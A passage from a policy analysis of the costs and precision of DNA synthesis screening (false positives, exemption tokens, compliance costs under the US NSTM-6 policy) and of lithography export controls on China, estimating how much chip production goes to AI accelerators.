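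An average false-positive rate can therefore hide a heavy burden on one group. A laboratory that orders *E. coli* genes every week could have many more orders flagged than one that works on plants, even if both buy from the same company.

Some apparent errors were disagreements about what is dangerous. One sequence came from *carB*, a gene in the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Many bacteria have versions of *carB*, which they use for ordinary metabolism. One program cleared the sequence as a harmless housekeeping gene. NIST had labelled it dangerous because experiments that disabled the gene suggested that it helps the bacterium survive the body's defences. The test therefore counted this as a missed hazard, though a customer might say the program had avoided a needless flag.

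Agreement on what to flag can remove many false positives. One developer's earlier program missed few hazards but mislabelled at least 138 sequences that all six current programs label correctly, so most of those sequences were presumably harmless. The developer then took part in exercises to reach agreement and brought its database into line with those of other developers. The new version detects more than 95% of dangerous sequences and labels more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

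*Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a similar pilot test that four makers of screening software and two DNA companies developed in 2023, before the NIST comparison. The test found some consensus and, as Laird and colleagues note, more doubt about bacteria than about viruses. The NIST results show the same pattern, since about two-thirds of the disputed sequences were bacterial.

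### Does better detection mean more flags?

If a developer lowers the similarity a program needs for a flag, the program will flag more hazards but also more harmless sequences. Developers can avoid this trade-off by giving the program better information, such as a fuller list of harmless relatives. The earlier program in the NIST comparison improved this way, and its false positives fell sharply while its detection rate stayed high.

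*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) shows how bad the trade-off can become when the screening program has too little information. Hasan took 200 known toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database. He then removed one family of toxins at a time from the reference list, such as those of a group of spiders or snakes, and tested whether the program could still recognise that family. The program's threshold had to be low enough to miss no more than about 5% of the toxins used for calibration.

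Using similarity alone, the program flagged every harmless protein in the test. The unfamiliar toxins looked no more like the listed ones than harmless proteins did, so the program could catch every toxin only by flagging everything. Hasan then added two signals. Five large language models read the database's description of each protein and estimated how hazardous it was, and another program measured how closely the description resembled those of known toxins. The combined method missed no toxins and flagged no harmless proteins for nine of the ten families. For the other family, it flagged one out of 20.

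Neither result shows how screening would perform at a real DNA company. The similarity measure was deliberately simple, so the 100% figure does not apply to the commercial programs that NIST tested. The combined method had unusually good information because expert curators had described every protein. A customer's order may come with no such description, and a malicious customer could write a false one. The samples were also small, with five to 29 toxins in each family. The method's mathematical guarantee was much weaker than its score, allowing an expected miss rate of 24% to 49%.

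Developers have also updated their screening programs to recognise dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), reports that the updated programs caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. That figure measures only detection, so it does not show whether the updates also led to more flags on harmless orders.

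These tests don't suggest that better detection requires more false positives. In the NIST comparison, the programs with the highest detection rates include the one with the highest false positive rate and one with among the lowest. But the comparison used 200-letter sequences. All six programs can already screen 50-letter windows, where related species are harder to tell apart, and NIST is still preparing a test at that length.

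### From test scores to real orders

Half of the sequences in the NIST comparison were dangerous, a far larger share than among real orders. This let NIST measure detection without testing a huge number of harmless sequences, but the test's accuracy score therefore doesn't show how likely a flag on a real order is to be correct.

Since August 2025 NIST has supported monthly screening tests for DNA companies, each with 200 dangerous and 200 harmless sequences that count towards the score. To pass, a company needs a detection rate above 95% and an accuracy above 75%. A company that caught every dangerous sequence could flag nearly half of the harmless ones and still pass. In the version of their paper published in *Applied Biosafety*, Laird and colleagues describe this kind of screening as a minimum acceptable level of performance.

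Companies do much better than that in practice. As of July 2026, the median detection rate was 96.75% and the median accuracy was 97.88%. A company with both median scores would have flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences.

That 1% rate is for 200-letter pieces, but customers often order much longer genes. A 5,000-letter order contains 25 such pieces. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the order would have a 22% chance of at least one. The true figure should be lower, since errors cluster in particular genes and organisms, but a rate per piece will usually understate the rate per order.

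The harmless sequences in the test are also easier to screen than many real orders, because NIST took them from ten organisms that are not known to infect people. Real customers order many borderline sequences, such as genes from the unregulated viruses that made up a large share of SecureDNA's flags. The test also includes no customer information, so it can't show how many flags a reviewer would quickly dismiss. Two companies that use the same program may also choose different settings. Order records like SecureDNA's are more informative on these points than any benchmark, but few companies have published them.

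### Exempted sequences

Companies can reduce the burden on legitimate users by not checking customers over matches that pose no danger. The 2024 US framework lets companies exempt sequences of concern that come from a regulated organism but have no known role in disease or toxicity. Companies do not have to verify that customers have a legitimate use for these sequences.

The Center for Health Security gives examples such as the genes for ribosomal RNA, which every cell needs to make proteins, and for hexokinase, an enzyme that processes sugar. These genes are found in both dangerous and harmless bacteria and don't make a bacterium dangerous. The framework allows no exemptions for regulated viruses or for any sequence that could restore or increase the virulence of a weakened strain that the government has taken off its list.

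Exemptions probably bring only a modest benefit to a program that already filters well. In SecureDNA's sample, about 15% of the sequences that matched a potential hazard, or around 0.13% of all sequences, came from regulated microbes but could not have made a harmless strain toxic. Exemptions should help more at companies whose software flags every gene from a listed bacterium.

Exempting genes from screening risks letting a harmful one through. Scientists do not know what every gene does, and experts disagree about whether *carB* is a housekeeping gene or a cause of disease. The usual test of harmlessness is whether a sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism, but Laird and colleagues warn that such a sequence is not necessarily benign.

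### Exemption tokens

Exempted sequences do not help researchers who need the dangerous ones, so SecureDNA offers exemption tokens, digital permits that let a known user order specific hazardous sequences without being denied each time.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine. A researcher selects ordinary influenza A and highly pathogenic bird flu from a list and sends the request to the institution's biosafety officer. The officer approves it with a security key and a certificate from a higher authority, such as a national agency. Members of the laboratory can then attach the resulting token to their orders, and the database will ignore matches to those two hazards. Each member must also prove their identity with a one-time code or a $20 to $30 physical key.

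A token can cover one order or all of a laboratory's approved work. To handle the rare chance match, a researcher ordering a large set of newly designed sequences can request a token for exactly that set. SecureDNA requires a basic token for any influenza A sequence, even from people with no interest in dangerous strains, because most circulating flu strains share many fragments with the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The basic token does not cover the fragments unique to the 1918 virus.

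Tokens could remove many of the repeated checks that NIST faced by replacing the check on every order with one advance approval. However, someone in an approved laboratory could then order a hazard for a purpose that the officer never considered. A laboratory token also covers close relatives and working variants of the approved hazard, which spares researchers many requests but widens what a misuser could obtain. The system depends on how careful the officers who sign the permits are, and institutions without their own officers can hire a commercial service.

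SecureDNA allows orders under a laboratory's token to go only to the laboratory's registered address, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to intercept the delivery. It also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact each time the token is used. These measures are weaker against an insider, who can receive the parcel without raising suspicion. The notice prevents misuse only if someone reads it and acts before the DNA arrives.

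## What screening costs researchers, institutions and DNA companies

Checking a flagged order seems to cost a DNA company about $20 to €100. Companies flag few orders, so the average cost across all orders is small. Other burdens are harder to measure and probably larger. Researchers lose time proving who they are, and some may drop a project. Under a policy that the White House issued in November 2026, a university could also lose its federal research money over a careless purchase.

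### What a company spends on each order

Software does most of the screening cheaply, but people have to interpret its flags. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), Diggans and Leproust of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, reported that commercial software for checking customers produced so many false positives that staff had to review a great many by hand. This set a minimum labour cost for taking on a new customer. Interpreting a sequence match generally required someone with a PhD in bioinformatics.

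DNA companies took on some of this labour voluntarily. The 2010 US guidance covered only the best match for each stretch of DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main trade body, instead had a person assess the complete list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

Diggans and Leproust also noted that the cost of screening an order stays roughly the same as DNA gets cheaper. If screening an order costs $2, that is 1% of the price of a $200 gene but 10% of the price of a $20 one. They wanted governments to fund shared databases and better software, so they had a reason to stress the expense.

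More recent figures come from RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic donor, commissioned. RAND's model assumes that a company spends €100 to check the customer behind each flagged order. RAND calls this a conservative estimate and suggests that better standards and tools could bring it below €75. Some companies cited a lower figure of $20 per customer check. At an assumed €50 an hour, €100 pays for two hours of a reviewer's time and $20 for less than half an hour.

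The average cost per order depends on the share of orders a company flags. In SecureDNA's sample of real orders, 0.86% of sequences matched a potential hazard. Spending €100 to check each match would add an average of €0.86 to every sequence sold. At the 5% ceiling that Laird and colleagues reported, the average would be €5. If each check cost $20 instead, the averages would be about 17 cents and $1.

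These averages leave out software, record-keeping and lost sales. Jason Gammack, a DNA company executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly to operate, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away sales. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory, partly because a competitor that skips it may win the order. A high cost helps his case, but as an executive he is also in a position to know what screening costs.

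### How long customers wait and how often companies refuse

For researchers, uncertainty about screening may be a bigger problem than the check itself. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports on interviews with DNA companies and scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said the biggest burden of screening came from not knowing what counts as good enough. Companies couldn't tell whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists didn't know which sequences a given company would flag, or what documents would clear a flagged order, and finding out delayed their work and took up staff time.

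Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours mandatory screening, and Franz was a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Their finding supports their proposal, since a mandate with clear criteria would reduce the uncertainty. They don't report how many people they interviewed or how long the delays lasted. Some interviewees had already publicly supported screening legislation and may be more patient with delays than the average biologist.

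Neither Hovde and colleagues nor Gammack surveyed a representative sample of researchers. Such a survey could measure how often companies flagged orders, how many days the reviews added and how often researchers gave up. Without that data, a hypothetical case can still show when a delay matters. If a gene normally takes ten working days to arrive, a review that holds it for two more lengthens the wait by a fifth. The same hold lengthens the wait by half for a short fragment that normally arrives in four days. A project with five rounds of design and testing would lose ten working days if the company held every order, but only two if the first review cleared the later orders.

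Final refusals seem to be much rarer than flags, though the evidence is thin. Gammack says they happen "occasionally". SecureDNA's software would have denied 0.41% of the sequences in its sample, but companies had already agreed to make all of them, so this is not a refusal rate. NIST eventually received its smallpox fragments from all twelve orders, but companies have more reason to trust a government laboratory than a new firm, so a new firm might not have done as well.

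### What the European and British cost studies count

RAND compared three ways to expand screening in the European Union over ten years. Voluntary guidance would let companies decide whether to screen. Conditional screening would apply to researchers who receive EU grants and to their suppliers, and mandatory screening would apply to everyone.

| Approach | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
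| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Condition of EU funding | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory across the EU | €4.6 billion |

RAND also estimates that each euro spent on mandatory screening would prevent €6 of losses. Together with the net benefit, that ratio implies that screening would cost roughly €0.9 billion a year. At €100 per flag, that would pay for nine million customer checks a year, or about 25,000 a day. SecureDNA's developers expected fewer than 100 first denials a day worldwide. Even if companies check many more orders than SecureDNA would deny, customer checks are very unlikely to make up most of the cost.

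The rest presumably comes from the two main costs RAND names, which are compliance work by suppliers and research organisations, and delays to research. RAND uses the term "research loss" for the value of legitimate work that screening delays, alters, prevents or drives out of the EU. This includes projects that researchers drop before placing an order, which don't appear in any company's records. But RAND based its estimates of research loss on what stakeholders said and on simplified assumptions about how organisations react to small cost increases. It did not fully quantify longer-term effects on innovation.

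In the UK, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a similar study in December 2025. Hovde and colleagues report its main result as £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. The British government has not adopted the recommendation. In a written answer in February 2026, the minister Lord Vallance said his department was still monitoring uptake of its voluntary 2024 guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

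Both ratios depend heavily on the assumed probability of a catastrophe and on how much screening is assumed to reduce it. RAND acknowledges that estimates for such rare events are sensitive to assumptions. Users also may not tolerate a rule with a favourable ratio, since a virologist who loses a month of work is no better protected than anyone else.

### What the new US policy asks of a laboratory

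The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It applies to institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research and to the subrecipients they pass some of it to. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these institutions may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The initiative, a nonprofit, wants Congress to extend this requirement to all buyers.

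The first new step for the vaccine laboratory that wants a viral gene is to check that its supplier is on a public list. The US health department will maintain this list with the agriculture department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that sells compliance training to research institutions. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a NIST-verified screener, verify the customer, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep its screening records and exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

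Laboratories already had to choose their suppliers carefully. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), federal agencies were to require funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy from suppliers that said they followed the 2024 framework. Researchers could check for this statement on a supplier's website. Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the same requirement into its terms for contractors.

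The older system required little paperwork from suppliers. A draft form from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) let them declare that they complied, and the official estimate was 20 minutes per response. That included reading the instructions, gathering the information and completing the form, but not the screening itself.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares that it complies | Uses a NIST-verified screener and meets the other federal requirements |
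| Screening length | 200-letter windows, with a planned cut to 50 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Maker checks the buyer | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

The rule on benchtop synthesizers could matter most to laboratories that bought a machine to avoid waiting for deliveries. New machines will need authorisation for each job, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins regards as a gap, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to, so owners of older machines can keep using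 them without paying for a replacement.

### One researcher's mistake and a whole university's funding

The penalties could burden universities more than the checks themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. NSTM-6 also makes compliance relevant to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. An institution that takes grant money while breaking the purchasing rule may therefore face a fraud case as well as a funding dispute.

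A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppose a university has 2,000 researchers who buy DNA, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of using an unlisted supplier by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is about an 86% chance that at least one researcher will make one that year. Officials may well excuse an honest mistake, but a university lawyer can't count on that. The safe response is to route all DNA purchases through a central office, train everyone and require advance approval. This places a small burden on every biologist at the university, including those who never order anything a screener would flag.

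Supporters of institutional liability want this effect on purchasing. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, that rules covering entire entities and all related federal funding would rapidly increase the use of screening. A university that buys only from listed suppliers gives other suppliers a strong reason to get on the list. But Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes NSTM-6, expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutional biosafety officers, 王 reports.

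How much work screening creates depends partly on NIST, which has to write the standards, verify the screeners and test suppliers before NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027. These duties are subject to available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford pointed out that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST verifies only a few screeners by the deadline, funded laboratories may find a familiar supplier missing from the list for reasons unrelated to the supplier's safety record.

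The 2024 framework had a similar problem. Under it, suppliers were to begin screening on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they come from no listed organism. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised, according to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026). NSTM-6 replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline. A supplier that had spent the autumn preparing for one standard without the promised guidance then had to prepare for another, which is the kind of burden that Hovde and colleagues' interviewees complained about.

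### Who bears more than an average share

Virologists and vaccine developers bear the most obvious extra burden because their work requires the sequences that screening is meant to detect. If a company flags half of a virology laboratory's orders and spends €100 checking each flagged order, the average cost is €50 per order, nearly 60 times the €0.86 average above. The company may absorb this cost, but the laboratory still has to answer the company's questions about the flagged orders.

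SecureDNA's exemption tokens are one way to spare these laboratories the same questions every time. Hovde and colleagues propose that the government give approved screeners its list of institutions registered to work with regulated pathogens and toxins, so that known users could skip repeated checks. But a vaccine company that needs only one harmless gene from a regulated virus might not be on that list, and would then still have to explain its order.

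Start-ups and community laboratories have less to show a reviewer than a university virologist, who has publications, an institutional address and a biosafety office. A three-person company may have a rented bench and a plan it wants to keep secret. Diggans and Leproust reported that the trade consortium's members would supply genes from regulated pathogens only to real government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories that could show they did legitimate research. A community laboratory might qualify as a non-profit research institution, but an amateur working alone would fit none of these categories.

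Identity checks also cost more per order for customers who order rarely. If a supplier spends $20 to verify a new customer and passes on the charge, a laboratory that places 50 orders in a year pays 40 cents per order, while someone who orders a single gene pays the full $20. Confidentiality may worry start-ups more than the fee. Under NSTM-6 a supplier may send an unpublished design to an outside screener, and Diggans and Leproust already regarded sequences as business-sensitive when they discussed sharing order data between companies. SecureDNA's developers built it to screen orders privately, which should reduce this risk.

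NSTM-6 does not directly cover start-ups and community laboratories that take no federal money. It may still affect many of them, because a supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone the same way.

Researchers in poorer countries may currently face few checks when they buy DNA locally. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) explains that many local suppliers have no duty to screen, often because national policy has not yet addressed the subject. Researchers who order from an American or European company may face more checks than an American colleague would, if the reviewer has never heard of their institution and can't easily confirm its address. This extra burden is plausible, but measuring it would take refusal records by country.

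Screening software needs regular updates as AI makes it easier to redesign dangerous proteins, and these updates will add to the cost wherever screening spreads. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* proposes that India provide this maintenance as an affordable service to laboratories at home and across the Global South, and presents it as a business opportunity for India rather than a burden.

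American laboratories that depend on cheap DNA may also pay more. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that the US biotechnology industry outsources a growing amount of low-cost bulk synthesis to China. When Hovde and colleagues wrote, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the 2024 framework. Federally funded laboratories that buy from other Chinese companies will have to switch suppliers unless those companies qualify under NSTM-6, and switching could raise their costs even for DNA that no program would flag.

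### Do mandates favour large suppliers?

Critics of mandatory screening worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves. Large DNA companies could support a costly standard because smaller rivals would find it harder to meet. This is plausible because fixed costs are higher per order for companies with fewer orders. Suppose certification, records and a part-time compliance officer cost any supplier $100,000 a year. A company with a million orders a year would pay 10 cents per order, and one with a thousand would pay $100.

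Diggans and Leproust gave this argument some support in 2019, well before the current dispute. They wrote that screening systems were expensive to build, and that companies with thin margins or low volumes had a strong financial incentive not to screen at all. They worked for a large company, so they were not arguing on their own behalf.

Hovde and colleagues reply that small suppliers mostly don't compete to sell cheap DNA. About four companies control much of the bulk market, and their main advantage over newcomers is the scale of their manufacturing. Dozens of smaller firms sell long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. In the example above, $100 is 2% of the price of a $5,000 order. But the same charge would double the price of a $100 gene, so their argument applies much better to specialists than to newcomers hoping to compete with the four large companies.

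Hovde and colleagues argue that screening has become cheap. Companies can now use one of several free programs, including SecureDNA, and some contractors will handle both sequence and customer checks. These options largely meet the need that led Diggans and Leproust to recommend open-source software for small companies. Companies still have to pay for human review, and Hovde and colleagues accept that this cost can be substantial.

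Small firms often work closely with each customer on a design, so they already know who is buying and why. In the third part of their reply, Hovde and colleagues expected that a mandate could let such firms document this process briefly instead of building a large system, though that depends on how officials write the rules. NSTM-6, which came nine months later, allows suppliers, manufacturers and resellers to meet some requirements jointly. But every order of 50 or more nucleotides still has to go through a verified screener, however well the supplier knows the customer. The cost to a small firm will depend on what verified screeners charge and how much proof the government wants.

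Some specialists worry more about concentration than Hovde and colleagues, who say that few experts consider capture a serious risk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Hopkins 2026), lists capture among the main challenges for screening policy. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes the supply of complex genes as concentrated in a few providers and countries, whereas Hovde and colleagues see a fragmented market of specialists. If IFP is right, losing even a few small suppliers could leave customers with little choice.

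The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would mandate screening across the whole US market. Their support doesn't show how much a mandate would burden small suppliers, because they might want to burden small rivals or might just be tired of losing orders to companies that don't screen. Hovde and colleagues report that experts estimate about 20% of orders go unscreened, so either motive is credible. Counting the small suppliers that join the federal list, and those that leave the market or sell only to private customers after October 2027, would provide much better evidence than anyone's stated reasons.

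## Which chips the restricted lithography tools make

No official can count the harmless chips that a lithography machine would have printed if its export had been approved, whereas a DNA company can count harmless orders because it reads every one. Current production is the best guide, since the refused machine would probably have printed much the same chips as the machines already running.

Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, use EUV machines mainly for phone, computer and AI processors. China's immersion machines mostly print ordinary chips. AI accelerators, which train and run large AI systems, probably take up about 1% of those machines' time, though the share is much higher in the few plants that make advanced chips.

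### From machine to product

Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres. These labels don't give the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest foundry, uses EUV for its 5 nm generation and everything newer. It makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors on its 5 nm process and chips for Apple and MediaTek on its 3 nm process, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes that the Apple chips go into computers as well as phones.

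Without EUV, immersion machines can make chips from about the 45 nm generation down to 7 nm, and possibly 5 nm. Plants with EUV machines still need older equipment, because deep ultraviolet machines, with or without immersion, print most layers of every modern chip, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House and State Department official's testimony to Congress.

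| Chips | Lithography | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and newer | EUV for the finest layers, deep ultraviolet for most others | Processors for new phones and computers, most AI accelerators |
| 7 nm | Usually immersion with repeated exposures | Huawei's phone processors and AI accelerators |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Immersion in China, some EUV elsewhere | Memory for phones, computers and servers |
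| About 14 to 45 nm | Immersion | Many car, industrial, network and display chips |
| Older generations | Machines without immersion | Many power-control chips and simple sensors |

A memory chip's technical label can be a poor guide to its use. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, has no EUV machines and sells memory for phones, computers and servers. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that it runs three plants, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. American rules class DRAM as advanced once its features shrink to 18 nm. CXMT has passed that threshold, so these everyday products count as advanced chips. AI accelerators, however, depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking DRAM chips. CXMT doesn't yet produce HBM in volume, but it could convert some of its ordinary lines to make it.

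### What TSMC and SMIC sell

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 69% of its wafer revenue from the generations that need EUV: 8% from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. Another 10% came from 7 nm. TSMC (2026) reported 66% for the EUV generations for the previous quarter.

TSMC earned 68% of its revenue from chips for high-performance computing, 21% from phone chips and 4% from car chips. The high-performance computing category includes ordinary computer processors, so the AI share must be lower than 68%. If a Chinese plant with EUV machines made a similar mix, much of its output would go into phones and laptops.

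Most Chinese phone makers don't need such a plant. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TSMC makes Oppo's and Xiaomi's own phone processors. The main exception is Huawei, which was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process until American export controls cut it off in 2020, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In 2023 Huawei began using its own phone processors again, which SMIC, China's largest foundry, made with an immersion process. Refusing EUV machines to China therefore burdens Huawei and SMIC far more than it burdens China's other phone makers.

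SMIC's sales look very different from TSMC's. The third-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何* (2026):

| Use | Share of SMIC's wafer revenue |
|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 40.6% |
| Industry and cars | 19.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 18.3% |
| Phones | 14.3% |
| Connected devices and wearables | 7.5% |

Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of SMIC's revenue, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. SMIC's accounts have no separate category for AI accelerators or weapons, so they can't directly show how much of its output is dangerous.

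Some mature chips are also used for AI, such as the power chips in AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts the company's second-quarter growth came mostly from AI-related chips other than central and graphics processors. These included power-management chips and parts for optical links. Someone who wants to slow the construction of Chinese AI data centres might consider those power chips dangerous, although the same designs could be used in factory robots.

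Revenue shares also overstate the share of wafers used for advanced chips, because an advanced wafer sells for much more. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* notes that TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm processes brought in 41% of its revenue for the quarter but accounted for a relatively small part of the 4.476 million wafers it shipped. If those wafers sold for $20,000 each, there would be about 960,000 of them, or 21% of the total. A foundry that earns a fifth of its revenue from advanced chips may therefore use well under a fifth of its wafers for them.

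### How many wafers AI chips need

The number of wafers that AI accelerators use can be estimated from the size of the chips. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and large dies fit badly on a round wafer because those at the edge are incomplete. Engineers use this approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (diameter ÷ 2)² ÷ die area − π × diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)

The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second part subtracts the incomplete dies. For a 600 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the result is 118 − 27, or about 90 dies. If 40% of them work, each wafer yields about 36 good dies, and one million good dies need about 27,600 wafers.

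The result depends heavily on the yield, the share of dies that work. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. At that yield, making the same million dies would take twice as many wafers.

Making dies smaller raises the share that work, because each is less likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and 40% of 600 mm² dies work, about 54% of 400 mm² dies should work. A wafer would then yield about 78 working dies at the smaller size, compared with 36 at the larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies in its Ascend accelerators from about 665 mm² to 400 mm².

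Estimates of China's capacity for such chips differ widely. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) puts all of China's current output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, citing unnamed sources in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Forecast capacity can exceed current output, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

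| Accelerator production in a year | Wafers | Share of 60,000 a month | Share of 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million dies of 600 mm², 40% yield | 27,600 | 4% | 12% |
| 1 million dies of 600 mm², 20% yield | 55,200 | 8% | 23% |
| 1.6 million dies of 600 mm², 40% yield | 44,100 | 6% | 18% |
| Huawei's 2026 output as Epoch AI estimates it, 40% yield | 64,000 | 9% | 27% |

The third row uses the 2026 target that Fedasiuk and Torres report for Huawei. The last row starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units, each with two dies. This row overstates the number of Chinese wafers because some of the dies come from a stock that TSMC made before Huawei lost access to its chips.

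Even on the lower capacity estimate, Huawei's accelerators would use about a quarter of China's advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of SMIC's advanced capacity went to other chips because small phone processors made better business sense. They warned that Huawei could quickly change this by making fewer phone chips and using the wafers for accelerators.

Accelerators account for a much smaller share of all Chinese chips. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about six million 300 mm wafers a year, so 64,000 wafers would be about 1% of it. The share is even smaller by number of chips. China made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*), or about 160,000 for each of the three million dies in Epoch AI's estimate. Counting chips understates the importance of accelerators, since one accelerator die can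 have hundreds of times the area of a simple power chip.

### A few machines would be enough

Wafer counts don't show how much lithography each type of chip requires, because an advanced wafer passes through the machines many more times than a mature one. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the immersion machines most common in China can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A machine running nonstop at the lower speed would make about 2.4 million wafer exposures a year.

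Suppose a real machine achieves half of that, and each 7 nm wafer needs 80 immersion exposures, which is probably an overestimate. Huawei's 64,000 wafers would then need about 5.1 million exposures, the work of four or five machines. Chinese buyers bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, 70% of ASML's sales of that type.

If four or five machines can print all of Huawei's accelerators, almost all the others must be printing something else, and refusing to export them mostly stops harmless production. That is an argument against broad controls. The same figure also supports broad controls, because a control that lets even a few machines through may not limit accelerators at all.

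Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could sustain several million 7 nm wafers, far more than even Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's capacity, 720,000 wafers a year. The machines could reach the higher figure only if they ran constantly on advanced chips and every other step in the plant kept up. It is therefore a poor estimate of what the machines actually print, though a reasonable measure of potential danger.

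The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the precision of refusing one more immersion machine. Fedasiuk and Torres put the number of these machines in China at several hundred, and the table uses 300.

| What counts as dangerous | Precision if the machine would do average work | Precision if it would go to a 7 nm plant |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators only | About 1% | 9–27% |
| All chips at 7 nm and below | 5–16% | 100% |
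| China's overall skill at making chips | 100% | 100% |

The ranges reflect the two capacity estimates. No similar estimate is possible for weapons, because neither foundry reports military sales.

### What one more machine would add

An additional machine may not make the average mix of chips. If China has plenty of 7 nm capacity but too little HBM, another immersion machine won't produce more accelerators and will probably print phone processors or car chips instead. If 7 nm capacity is the limit, a new machine in an advanced plant could be used directly for accelerator production.

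Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both conclude that memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, partly because Huawei designed a version that probably uses ordinary memory. That version accounts for half of the total. The HBM shortage was therefore less of a barrier than it seemed in 2025.

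Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design capability. Both shortages could be real, since Huawei may have enough wafers while smaller designers have to wait. The lower capacity estimate also makes a shortage more plausible. If China produces under 20,000 advanced wafers a month and Huawei's accelerators take a quarter of them, phone processors and 15 accelerator designers have to share the rest. Refusing a machine to an advanced plant would then have a higher precision than the average mix implies.

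### Why the controls cover so much harmless production

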